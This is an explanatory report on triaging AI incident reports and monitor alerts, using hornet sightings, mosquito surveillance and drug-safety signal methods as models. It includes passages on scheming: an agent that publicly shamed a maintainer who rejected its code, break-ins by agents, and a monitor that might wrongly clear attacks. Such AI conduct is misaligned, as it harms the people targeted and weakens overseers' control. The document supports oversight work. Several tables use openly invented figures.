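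Hornet programmes differ in how much evidence they require. New Zealand officials want reports only from people who have a specimen or a clear photograph, or who have found a possible nest, according to Northland Regional Council's *Yellow-legged hornet*. The UK accepts reports without photographs and passes the credible ones to volunteer beekeepers. New Zealand's rule saves checking time but excludes people who only saw a hornet fly past. The UK's approach is better for a rare and serious hazard if someone can make the first check with little effort.

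Requiring a working demonstration of a software flaw no longer ensures that the reporter has made an effort, because AI tools can now produce one with "just a prompt or two" (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). A demonstration still makes the flaw quicker to check. AI behaviour is often hard to reproduce, so a laboratory should ask researchers who report it for the original transcript and settings instead of a demonstration.

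Identity rules are meant to hold people accountable for careless reports. The bans at curl failed because banned reporters could open new accounts for free, so a laboratory that pays for reports should verify who it is paying. But requiring names from everyone would discourage employees who fear for their jobs, and they are among the few people likely to see a serious internal failure.

Limits on volume also depend on identity, since anyone can evade them with a second account. In October 2026, curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor may have open at once to two. A similar limit on reports of rare AI incidents would lose very little, because a genuine witness seldom has more than one or two to report. A laboratory can make exceptions for bulk senders it has invited. Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* how curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single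 email after enrolling in a scanning service run by Anthropic. Maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so most of the mistaken reports were still useful.

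## Sorting reports when reviewers are few

The more willing people are to report, the longer the reviewers' queue becomes. In 2020, after a newspaper article about "murder hornets" went viral, residents of Washington State sent in thousands of suspected sightings of the northern giant hornet (*Vespa mandarinia*), then usually called the Asian giant hornet. A small group of these hornets can destroy a honeybee colony.

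### 4,440 reports and 14 positives

*Confirming the Buzz about Hornets* (2021), a problem from the student Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM), includes 4,440 of these reports, each labeled by the state's department of agriculture.

| Label | Meaning | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | A giant hornet | 14 | 0.3% |
| Negative | Not a giant hornet | 2,069 | 46.6% |
| Unverified | Too little information to decide | 2,342 | 52.7% |
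| Unprocessed | Not yet classified | 15 | 0.3% |

"Positive" corresponds to "confirmed", "negative" to "discarded" and "unverified" to "unresolved". One of the 14 positives is an entry for a nest in Canada that officials had already destroyed, so at most 13 were new finds.

Public reports were worth checking even though only about one in 300 was confirmed. The public supplied half of the confirmed detections, including those that were crucial to finding the nests, according to the Washington Invasive Species Council. *Detection and description of four Vespa mandarinia (Hymenoptera, Vespidae) nests* (Looney, Carman and colleagues, 2023) describes one case. In late September 2020, an entomologist visited a site after a homeowner's report and netted a hornet, but it would not fly once it had a tracking tag. The homeowner caught another, which flew out of range within an hour. Nearby traps then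 caught four more, and a radio tag on one of them led the team about 240 metres to a nest inside an alder tree.

In 2021, reports from a site near the Canadian border led to a second nest, a homeowner's makeshift trap led to a third, and another public report led to a fourth. The public had therefore helped find every nest in the United States. Officials declared the hornet eradicated there in December 2024.

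Washington's staff reviewed every sighting. If each review took five minutes, all 4,440 would have taken 370 hours, which is manageable. Following up in the field took far more work. Staff checked ordinary traps every 7 to 10 days and live traps six days a week, so they could not set traps around every garden where someone had seen a large wasp. Triage matters most just before the most laborious step, which for an AI laboratory is usually having a person read a long transcript and trace what an agent did.

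### Turning clues into odds

Reviewers can combine several clues about a report by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as they can with a monitor's alerts. A clue's likelihood ratio is the share of true reports that have it divided by the share of false reports that have it.

The percentages below are invented, because 14 positives are too few to measure them well, but their directions fit what is known. Worker hornets forage up to 8 km from their nest, and a new queen may settle about 30 km away. Lu, Zheng and Qiu (2021), in *Asian Giant Hornet Control based on Image Processing and Biological Dispersal*, found the positives concentrated in the north-west of the state. They also found that true and mistaken reports both start to rise in May and peak around September, so the season is a weak clue to whether a report is true.

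| Clue | Share of true reports | Share of false reports | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photograph that seems to show a giant hornet | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| No photograph | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Within 8 km of a known detection | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| More than 30 km from any known detection | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 |
| Seen in September | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Seen between December and April | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |

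An average report starts with odds of 1 to 300. A strong report has a convincing photograph, comes from within 8 km of a known detection and dates from September. Its ratios multiply to 50 × 20 × 1.25 = 1,250, so its odds are 1,250 to 300, a probability of about 81%. A weak report has no photograph, comes from the far side of the state and dates from April. Its ratios multiply to 0.4 × 0.0625 × 0.4 = 0.01, so its odds are 1 to 30,000.

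Several teams have tried versions of this on the Washington data. In *Priority prediction of Asian Hornet sighting report using machine learning methods*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021) combined location, month, number of photographs and wording in one statistical model. They weighted errors on true reports 311 times as heavily as errors on false ones, because otherwise the model could do well by rejecting everything. The average accuracy was 83.5%, but each round of testing can have included only about three true reports. The number of photographs is also a crude measure, since someone can send five pictures of a bumblebee.

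*Mathematical Contest in Modeling C Oxford Team answer* (2021) used an image classifier on the photographs, and it classified about 90% of later pictures correctly. If it was equally accurate on giant hornets and other insects, a flag from it would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the odds of a giant hornet from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 33. The team found that the written notes added little, and one reporter had written only that the insect "scared the hell out of me".

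These tests all used old data, so they don't show that Washington would have found its nests sooner with a score. The method also has three weaknesses that matter for AI reports.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent among true reports and among false ones. Suppose a wasp that resembles the giant hornet is common around the known detections, so that 5% of false reports from there, rather than 1%, include a convincing photograph. The photograph's ratio then falls from 50 to 10, and the strong report's probability from 81% to 45%.

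Ratios estimated from a handful of true cases are also very uncertain. If one of 14 true reports came from more than 30 km away, the real share of true reports from that far away could be anywhere between 0.2% and 34%, and the ratio for a distant report could be anywhere between 0.002 and 0.4.

The third weakness is the most dangerous, because a score based on past cases tends to rank the first case of something new too low. The first giant hornet confirmed in the United States was found dead on a porch in Blaine in December 2019, about 90 km from the Canadian nest. Even with a convincing photograph, its odds under the ratios above would have been only about 1 to 240, hardly better than an average report. It was confirmed because entomologists obtained the insect itself. Another dead hornet, found well to the south in June 2021, was unrelated to the population the state was tracking.

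For reports about AI agents, a full transcript could serve the same purpose as the photograph, and a match with the model version and tools of a confirmed incident could replace distance. A laboratory would have to measure the ratios on reports it has already checked, and they would probably be misleading for a kind of failure it has never seen.

### Spending 100 reviewer hours

In the month when the imaginary laboratory has ten incidents, the second check passes 109 of the 10,009 alerts and clears the other 9,900, which contain an average of 0.45 true alerts. If the laboratory's reviewers have 100 hours a month and a typical check takes 20 minutes, they can check 300 alerts, or 3% of the total.

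Ranking alerts by probability alone would waste much of that time. A better score is the probability that the alert is true, times the loss prevented if it is, divided by the hours the check takes. The table applies this score to four invented alerts.

| Alert | Probability | Loss averted if true | Time to check | Value per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent broke into another company's system | 0.1% | $5 million | 20 minutes | $15,000 |
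| Agent deleted a customer's files | 20% | $5,000 | 20 minutes | $3,000 |
| Model deceived its developer | 1% | $1 million | 10 hours | $1,000 |
| Agent read a file it was told to leave alone | 50% | $100 | 10 minutes | $300 |

The alert least likely to be true comes first, and the most likely comes last. All four alerts are worth checking if reviewer time costs $60 an hour, which matches the $20 per check assumed earlier.

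Reviewers should therefore stop when an hour of checking averts less than $60 of loss or when they have used their 100 hours, whichever comes first. If they run out of time while checking the next alert would still avert $900 of loss an hour, the laboratory should hire more reviewers. If it instead raises the $60 cut-off so that the queue always fits the staff, it should record what the next alert was worth, or managers will see an empty queue and assume that nothing was left unchecked.

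A ranking like this depends on estimated probabilities, which are least reliable for severe and unfamiliar events. The laboratory should therefore reserve some hours for a person to look promptly at every severe claim, whatever its estimated probability. It should judge severity by what the evidence would mean if true. If the laboratory relied on the reporter's wording, outsiders who want attention would soon describe everything as catastrophic.

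Suppose 100 alerts concern severe harm, ten of which the second check passed and 90 of which it cleared. The laboratory could divide its time like this:

| Route | Alerts in the group | Alerts checked | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast route for severe claims | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Other alerts that passed the second check | 99 | 99 | 33 |
| Random sample of the other cleared alerts | 9,810 | 100 | 33 |

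Nearly two-thirds of this time goes to the 190 checks on cleared alerts, which would find about one incident every ten years if the second check works as well as the laboratory believes. These checks guard against the second check being much worse than anyone thinks. For example, it might have learned to clear any attack that takes place during an authorised security test. It would then clear alerts like those that the Claude break-ins could have produced, and only the fast route would bring them to a person.

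### What a sample of rejected reports can reveal

The random sample is a weak safeguard when incidents are rare. If reviewers check n rejected alerts and find no incidents, they can be 95% confident that the true share of incidents is below about 3 / n. After 100 checks, the limit is 3%, so the 9,810 rejected alerts could still include nearly 300 incidents. After a year and 1,200 checks with no incidents found, the limit is 0.25%, or about 25 incidents a month. The sample would show if the second check were missing hundreds of incidents, but it probably wouldn't show if the check were missing only four.

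The same sample is very informative for a common harm. If an office rejects 10,000 fraud reports a month and 2% of them are true, a sample of 100 will contain about two true reports. Within a month or two, the office will learn that it is rejecting reports from roughly 200 real victims a month.

A laboratory looking for rare incidents can find more of them with its 100 checks by concentrating on the cleared alerts that came closest to passing. Suppose it draws 80 from the closest 500 and 20 from the other 9,310. If half of the missed incidents are among those 500, each missed incident has, on average, about an 8% chance of being in the sample, compared with 1% if all 100 were drawn at random from the full set.

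Reviewers then have to weight the incidents they find. An incident among the 80 represents about six in its group (500 / 80), while an incident among the 20 represents about 466 (9,310 / 20). One incident is too little evidence for an estimate of 466, but it is a good reason to check several hundred more alerts right away. The 20 are worth keeping because they are the only alerts in this sample that could reveal incidents that the second check scores very low.

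The person who rechecks a rejected report should not know that it was rejected, because knowing may lead them to repeat the first opinion. Blind rechecking is common where people grade evidence, and a laboratory can do it with almost no effort by mixing the reports sampled for rechecking into the ordinary queue.

### Unverified reports that someone closes

Washington left more than half of its reports unverified. An office under pressure could easily close such reports as negative because nearly all of them are mistaken, but it would then miss any that were correct.

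One unverified report, from January 2020, describes a "massive loss of bees, decapitated", with no hornet found. Its location is about 5 km from two confirmed detections, within a hornet's foraging range. Looney and colleagues mention that two honeybee colonies in the same region were lost in autumn 2019 in ways that strongly resembled giant hornet attacks in Japan, although nobody collected a hornet at either. A reviewer had no grounds for marking the January report positive, but marking it negative would have removed one of the better clues to where the hornets were.

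If the unverified reports were correct as often as those the state could classify (14 in 2,083), they would include about 16 real hornet sightings, more than the state confirmed. At a tenth of that rate, they would include one or two. The actual number was probably much smaller than 16, because many of these reports came from parts of Washington where nobody ever confirmed a hornet. Nobody can tell from the labels which figure is closer, and relabelling the reports would hide that uncertainty.

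Closing unverified reports would also corrupt any score based on the data. Reviewers can rarely confirm a report without a photograph or a specimen, so true sightings without one usually stay unverified. If the office files these as negative, reports without photographs will appear in the data to be almost never true. The score will then rank them last, nobody will follow them up, and the next version of the data will seem to confirm the score. An AI laboratory would make the same error if it marked every report about a session with missing logs as discarded.

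Unverified reports can also become useful later. People in Spain send pictures of mosquitoes through an app called Mosquito Alert. Three entomologists grade each picture, for example as a "probable" or "confirmed" invasive species, and a supervisor reviews the combined result, according to *Integrating Citizen Science and Field Sampling into Next-Generation Early-Warning Systems*. In 2018, the invasive species *Aedes japonicus* was first found in northern Spain. *At the tip of an iceberg* describes how experts then rechecked all the reports from the north and reclassified two from before the discovery as probable sightings, the older from April 2017. Nobody confirmed either in the field, but the review suggests that the mosquito had been there for at least a year before anyone recognised it.

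Lu and colleagues did something similar by computer. Fourteen positives were too few to train an image classifier, so they used 509 photographs of giant hornets from other sources. The classifier then labelled three unidentified Washington reports as giant hornets. These may well be false alarms, but the state could still send someone to check because it had kept the reports open.

The easiest remedy is to ask for the missing evidence. Washington's entomologists often replied to unverified reports, in one case with "Please try and get a picture if you see them again!" An AI office can ask for the transcript, the time and the session identifier. It has to ask quickly, because a laboratory may delete the logs after 30 days.

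### How AI monitors sort reports now

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a cut-off high enough for people to review every alert above it. The roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from the first five months of monitoring went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams for review, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is about 200 alerts a month, which would take 67 hours to review at 20 minutes each, or less than half of one person's working month.

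OpenAI therefore has enough reviewers at that cut-off and could probably use a lower one. But these counts don't show how many of the 1,000 alerts were real incidents, or how many incidents scored too low to reach a person.

A public project has to work with much worse evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for signs of scheming, defined as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. The researchers searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

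| Stage | Number left | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Reports kept by a cheap language model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Reports scoring at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The first model was told to keep a post if in doubt, because a missed incident could not be recovered later, but the second was told to choose the lower score if in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence pointed to something worse. This arrangement allowed three people to sort more than three million posts. Measles surveillance similarly uses a wide definition for suspected cases and a strict one for confirmed cases.

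The number of incidents depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, the score for clear evidence that is partial, minor or open to some doubt. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182. Shaffer Shane and colleagues meant the scores to help decide what to investigate first, and an entry in their list is closer to a well-supported suspected case than to a confirmed incident. They looked further into some entries. In the highest-scoring case, with 8 points, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer documented the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for such behaviour.

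To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models graded 52 selected posts. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a near miss as partial agreement. It was 0.70 between the two experts, and 0.77 between their consensus and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that then did the scoring.

This is good evidence that the model grades posts much as the experts do. It is weaker evidence about how many credible reports the system misses, because the 52 posts were not a random sample of what it rejected. The stronger model rejected 182,525 reports. If only 0.5% of those were credible, it missed 913, more than the 895 it accepted. Checking 600 rejected reports at random and finding no credible ones would just about rule out a miss rate that high. That would take a team of this size perhaps a few weeks, and it would do more to make the count credible than further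 tests of agreement.

The study also found that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while the reports that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold. Scheming-related behaviour may have become more common, or people may have started to post better evidence of it. Either way, the kinds of misbehaviour in this list are no longer rare in absolute number, although they made up only about one in 3,800 of the posts collected.

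Triage also requires judging severity, and people often disagree about it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database in five ways. The experts' agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The experts then discussed their answers and reached a consensus, which served as the standard for the models.

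On three of the five classifications, several models agreed with that consensus at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight scored below chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the experts' agreement on all five classifications. It also gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

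These results are less impressive than they sound. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves a score by ten percentage points, and the researchers tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing. A kappa of 0.31 is also low, so equalling it is a modest achievement. The incidents were already in the database, so the pilot doesn't show whether a model can tell a real incident from a look-alike.

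When experts agree this little on where an incident falls on a fine severity scale, a queue sorted by that scale is partly random. A reviewer can more reliably answer a few plain questions, such as whether anyone could die if the report is true, or whether an agent acted outside the systems it was allowed to use. A "yes" to any of them should be enough to send the report down the fast route. The scheming study's higher agreement suggests that detailed definitions with examples help too, although its selected posts may have been easier to grade.

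### Settings for a public database and for a laboratory

A public database and a laboratory's monitor should sort reports differently. A database usually has a news story or a screenshot, and its editors may need hours of correspondence to learn more. They can't stop an agent or inspect its logs. Publishing a false report may also damage the reputation of whoever it names. A laboratory can read the whole transcript, check most claims in minutes and switch the agent off.

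Suppose a database's editors have 40 hours a month and a proper check takes two hours. They can check 20 reports, compared with the laboratory's 300. They should spend most of that time on severe claims and on reports whose evidence will soon disappear, and either publish the rest with a label such as "alleged" or hold them as unresolved. They also need a way to pass on severe claims before confirming them, as the Washington Invasive Species Council did with the first hornet when it immediately forwarded a homeowner's report to the state's entomologists.

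The laboratory's main risk is trusting its own filters. It has enough evidence to check rejected alerts properly, so it should spend a larger share of its time doing so. The table gives a starting point for each and shows how well the evidence supports it.

| Setting | Public database | Laboratory monitor | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sort | A cheap model that keeps doubtful reports, then a stricter one | An automated monitor, then a second check that uses different evidence | In use for AI; the share of incidents missed is mostly unknown |
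| Cut-off for a human check | The 15 or so most valuable reports a month | Every alert that passes the second check | Calculated from invented costs; each office needs its own |
| Severity | A few yes-or-no questions | The same questions | Inferred from the experts' disagreement in MIT's pilot |
| Fast route | Forward to the developer or regulator the same day, marked "suspected" | A person with the power to pause the agent looks within an hour | Inferred from hornet and disease control |
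| Rejected reports | Reread about 25 a month, at five minutes each | Fully check about 100 a month, most of them near the cut-off | Standard sampling theory; not tested on rare AI incidents |
| Unresolved reports | Ask for the transcript; reread old reports when a new kind of incident appears | Save the logs before they expire; reread in the same way | Rereading worked for mosquitoes in Spain; inferred for AI |

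Incident databases and developers can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Database editors who receive a screenshot of a misbehaving agent can seldom establish what happened, but the developer could do so in minutes if the report included a session identifier. The developer may never have received an alert about that session, so the report can reveal an incident that its monitoring missed. If the developer then tells the editors whether it confirmed or discarded the report, they can close an entry that would otherwise stay unresolved.

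## Finding patterns across many weak reports

Reviewers can't resolve some reports, however carefully they check them. If a patient taking a cancer drug gets a rash around a tattoo, the doctor can't tell whether the drug caused it, because tattoos sometimes become inflamed anyway. If many patients on that drug report such rashes and few other patients do, the drug becomes a plausible cause. In 2025, the European regulators' safety committee assessed skin reactions around tattoos in people taking six related cancer drugs and recommended updating the product information, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EudraVigilance is Europe's database of suspected side effects.

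Drug-safety agencies use the term "signal" for a possible link between a drug and a harm that deserves investigation. Their methods for finding signals could suit AI harms that no single conversation can prove, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. These methods add little when each incident is well documented, as with the four Claude break-ins.

### Comparing one product with all the others

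Suppose an AI incident database holds 10,000 reports. One product has 100 of them, and three of those describe dangerous medical advice. All other products together have 9,900, of which 20 describe the same harm.

| | Dangerous medical advice | Any other harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This product | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| All other products | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds of this harm in the two rows:

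reporting odds ratio = (3 / 97) / (20 / 9,880) ≈ 15

A ratio of 1 means that this harm makes up the same share of reports for this product as for the others. To get the 95% interval, an analyst adds the reciprocals of the four counts, takes the square root, multiplies it by 1.96 and raises e to that power. The result here is 3.4. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 3.4 gives an interval of about 4.5 to 52. The interval is wide mainly because the product has only three reports of the harm. Its lower end is still well above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and an agency would probably look at the three reports together.

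Now suppose a news story about the product prompts ten more people to report dangerous advice, all of them mistakenly. The product then has 13 such reports among 110, and the ratio rises to about 66, with an interval of 32 to 137. The new interval is narrower relative to the ratio, and it excludes the original ratio of 15. The ten mistaken reports make the estimate look more certain because the interval allows for chance but not for mistaken reports.

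Agencies call this method disproportionality analysis. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, stress that it can find associations but can't show that a drug caused the harm.

### Restraining ratios based on few reports

A large database has so many combinations of product and harm that some will stand out by chance. An analyst can calculate how many reports to expect for each combination if product and harm are unrelated. For the invented product, that is 100 × 23 / 10,000, or 0.23 reports, so three reports are about 13 times the expected number. If a database has 100,000 combinations with an expected count of 0.01 each, about 1,000 of them will have at least one report by chance, which is at least 100 times the expected number.

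Shrinkage pulls the ratio of observed to expected reports towards 1, most strongly when there are few reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs WHO's database of suspected side effects, does this by adding 0.5 to both counts.

| Reports | Expected | Ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 13 | 4.8 |
| 13, after the news story | 0.36 | 36 | 16 |
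| 300 | 23 | 13 | 12.8 |

A ratio based on a single report no longer outranks all the others, while a ratio based on 300 reports hardly changes. More elaborate methods use the whole database to decide how much to adjust each ratio.

Shrinkage slows the detection of harms that really are rare, because it treats a genuine first case the same way as a coincidence. This is another reason to keep a fast route for severe claims. Shrinkage also gives little protection against publicity. The news story raises the shrunken ratio from 4.8 to 16.

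### Publicity and lawsuits

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed. Before any press coverage, the national centre received six a month. The centre received an average of 79 a month while television news covered patients' complaints in late 2018. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the coverage had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Total reports averaged six a month again in the other four months between August 2018 and March 2019.

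MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice or develop symptoms and blame the drug. Reports quickly fell back to six a month, which supports this explanation because patients were presumably still taking the drug. But the coverage may also have prompted people to report real reactions they had kept to themselves. MacKrill and colleagues cite estimates that national databases receive reports of fewer than 10% of adverse reactions. The surge therefore shows that publicity increased reporting, but not how many of the reports were wrong.

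Official inquiries can also increase reporting. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* suggests that a 2023 European inquiry into weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts probably did so.

Lawsuits can distort the record even more. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, has been the subject of mass litigation in the US over bone and kidney injuries. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a reporting odds ratio of 158 for bone death with the drug in the US database. Lawyers submitted 84.5% of those cases. Among reports from health professionals alone, the ratio was 6.3, close to the 6.2 in Canada's database and not far below the 10.5 in Japan's.

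An AI database can make the same comparison if it records who sent each report and when. If a ratio is high only among reports that arrived after a news story or came from law firms, it reflects publicity and does not yet show a pattern of harm. The office should leave those reports out of this calculation but keep them on file, since some may be true.

### Duplicates, masking and missing exposure

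Duplicates are especially misleading when counts are small. If the three reports of dangerous advice all describe one conversation, the product has only one case. The ratio then falls from 15 to about 5, and its interval of 0.7 to 38 includes 1, so there is no longer a signal.

Finding duplicates is hard even for specialists. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method tested on WHO's database of 44 million reports. For drugs, 54% of the pairs the method flagged were duplicates, and it caught 40–86% of known duplicates, depending on the country or agency that supplied them. For vaccines, the figures were 92% and 80–85%. A person should therefore check flagged drug reports before merging them, because merging two separate cases can hide a real pattern.

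Masking happens when one product has so many reports of a harm that the same harm no longer stands out for any other product. Suppose the invented database gains 1,000 reports about another company's chatbot, 500 of them about dangerous medical advice. The first product still has three such reports in 100, but its ratio falls from 15 to 0.6. Repeating the calculation without the dominant product corrects for this.

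Qi and colleagues show how strong masking can be. They chose 34 common drugs with no plausible link to bone death, whose ratios should have been near 1. The median was 0.16, because a few other drugs accounted for so many of the reports. Leaving those drugs out raised the remaining ratios about 2.35-fold. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Masking is probably a greater risk in AI databases, because they are small and a few well-known chatbots attract much of the press coverage.

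The most basic weakness of the reporting odds ratio is that it compares reports with other reports, not with the amount of use. If the company fixes unrelated faults and the product's other reports fall from 97 to 30, the ratio for dangerous advice rises from 15 to 49, although the advice is no worse. A product that is five times as dangerous as its competitors in every respect can have a ratio of 1 for every harm. An office that knows how much people use each product should calculate incident rates instead, although these also depend on how willing people are to report incidents.

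### Weighing the quality of reports

Disproportionality analysis gives a vague one-line complaint the same weight as a full case history. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's vigiRank method also considers what the reports contain. Where a triage score ranks single reports, vigiRank ranks combinations of a drug and a suspected side effect, using five clues:

- how many reports are nearly complete;
- how many arrived in the last three years;
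- whether people report the combination disproportionately often;
- how many reports include a written account of the case;
- how many countries report the combination more often than expected.

A statistical model fitted to past signals weights these clues and combines them into a score between 0.011 and 0.34. A combination with only disproportionate reporting scores 0.023. A fictional combination with disproportionate reporting and eight reports scores 0.19. Three of its reports are nearly complete, three are recent, three include written accounts, and four countries show an excess.

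*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) compares vigiRank's first real use, in 2014, with the centre's records from 2009 to 2013, when the centre relied on disproportionality alone.

| | vigiRank | Disproportionality alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combinations that staff assessed | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent for in-depth assessment | 18 | 215 |
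| Became signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Assessments for each signal | 32 | 84 |

The difference is statistically significant, but vigiRank's share is based on only six signals, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 7%. The method's own developers made the comparison, and the centre had changed its staff and working methods in the meantime. Staff also worked down from the highest vigiRank scores, whereas they had previously assessed every combination that newly crossed a threshold. The result is good evidence that vigiRank saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't measure how many real side effects received low scores and went unexamined.

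An AI database could use similar clues, such as whether reports include full transcripts and come from unconnected customers. It would have to fit its own weights for these clues using a collection of past signals.

### From 1.8 million reports to 60 signals

The European Medicines Agency's figures for 2025 show how much a large system filters.

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Reports received, including follow-ups | 1,765,581 |
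| Potential signals that the agency reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Signals from that review that reached the safety committee | 33 |
| Signals from national authorities that reached the committee | 27 |
| Confirmed signals that the committee assessed | 60 |
| Assessments that led to a recommended change in product information | 26 |

Of the 1,201 potential signals, 2.7% reached the committee. The agency closed 894, kept 99 under observation and was still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. There were 60 confirmed signals in total, but 27 of them came from national authorities and are not among the 1,201. A confirmed signal means only that a link deserves the committee's attention, so it is weaker than a confirmed incident. For 12 of the 60, the committee decided that routine monitoring was enough.

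The reviews were probably still worthwhile, because one new warning can protect everyone who takes the drug. The agency also uses sources other than reports. Screening EudraVigilance produced 68% of the potential signals, and scientific literature produced another 27%.

Europe also tried having companies search the database for signals about selected substances. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent 61 stand-alone notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. This is weak evidence about how hard the companies looked, because regulators may have found most signals first, but it is still a reason not to leave the analysis of AI incident reports entirely to developers.

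### When side effects outnumber the disease

Successful vaccination can make this kind of record misleading. Suppose a disease puts 10,000 children in hospital every year, and a vaccine eliminates it while causing ten serious reactions a year. The vaccine is no more dangerous than when it was introduced, but now every hospital case in the record comes from the vaccine. Parents who see only that record may reasonably wonder why they should vaccinate, because it doesn't show the 10,000 cases the vaccine prevents each year.

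Coincidences add to the problem. Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and an unrelated illness affects one person in 1,000 each year. About 77 of them will develop the illness in the four weeks after vaccination, even if the vaccine is harmless. Many will suspect the vaccine, and examining any one patient may not rule it out.

When an agency knows how many people received a vaccine, it can compare the observed number of cases with the expected 77. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* describes this as the main alternative to disproportionality analysis. If the vaccine causes ten extra cases, the total rises to 87, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If the illness were so rare that only one case was expected, ten extra would be obvious. The comparison also requires nearly complete reporting. If people report only half of the 87 cases, the agency sees about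 43 and may conclude that the vaccine protects against the illness.

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign produced millions of such reports. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* counts about 4.2 million European reports for COVID-19 vaccines from 2021 to 2023, compared with 114,000 for 47 comparison vaccines. In 2021, people outside the health professions sent 57% of the reports for COVID-19 vaccines and 33% of those for the comparison vaccines. These numbers mostly reflect how many people were vaccinated and how closely they were watching for side effects, but some of the reports may describe real side effects. In 2025, hospital admissions among elderly people who had received a live chikungunya vaccine led to a formal European review.

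AI safeguards can create the same imbalance. Suppose a chatbot interrupts conversations about self-harm and directs users to a helpline. If this works, reports of harm become scarce, and most complaints come from novelists and nurses whose conversations it interrupted needlessly. A company that reads only its current complaints will miss the harm the safeguard prevents. It should read them alongside harm figures from before the safeguard was introduced, and estimate how many conversations would go badly without it.

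When hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many will suffer a mental health crisis soon after a conversation, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Researchers need to know how many such crises to expect by coincidence before they can tell whether the observed number is high.

### Fields that AI databases lack

To find patterns, an analyst has to know which reports concern the same thing. European regulators keep a register of 1.4 million medicine entries that lists each product's active ingredients, strength and form, and in 2025 they recoded about 84,000 drug names and substances that reporters had entered. AI incident databases have nothing comparable. Their entries describe the organisations involved, the system's function, the people affected and the type of harm, but often lack technical details.

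| Missing information | Nearest equivalent for drugs | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | Active ingredient | A fault in one version looks like unrelated faults in many products |
| Deployment, such as tools, instructions and type of user | Dose and the illness being treated | A product for vulnerable users looks worse than its model is |
| Exposure | Number of patients, which is usually missing too | No one can calculate an incident rate |

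The second row matters as much for drugs. Voxelotor treats sickle-cell disease, which can cause bone death, so patients who take it would have more bone death than other patients even if the drug were harmless. When Qi and colleagues compared reports only within the same illness, voxelotor's ratio was 0.97, which suggests no excess. Analysts should likewise compare a companion chatbot with other companion chatbots, not coding agents.

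The small size of public AI incident databases is another obstacle. EudraVigilance holds nearly 17.9 million cases, while the three public AI databases that Allmendinger and colleagues merged held 9,001 incidents. If those incidents were divided by product and type of harm, most combinations would have at most two, and shrinkage would rightly pull their ratios close to 1. Disproportionality analysis is more promising for user complaints at a large company, which can also add the model version and deployment from its own logs.

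### Linking reports to known incidents

AI databases are ahead in one respect, grouping reports about the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The software converts the text of each report into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by similarity. The right incident was among the top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 77.2% using titles alone and 58.4% using a traditional keyword search.

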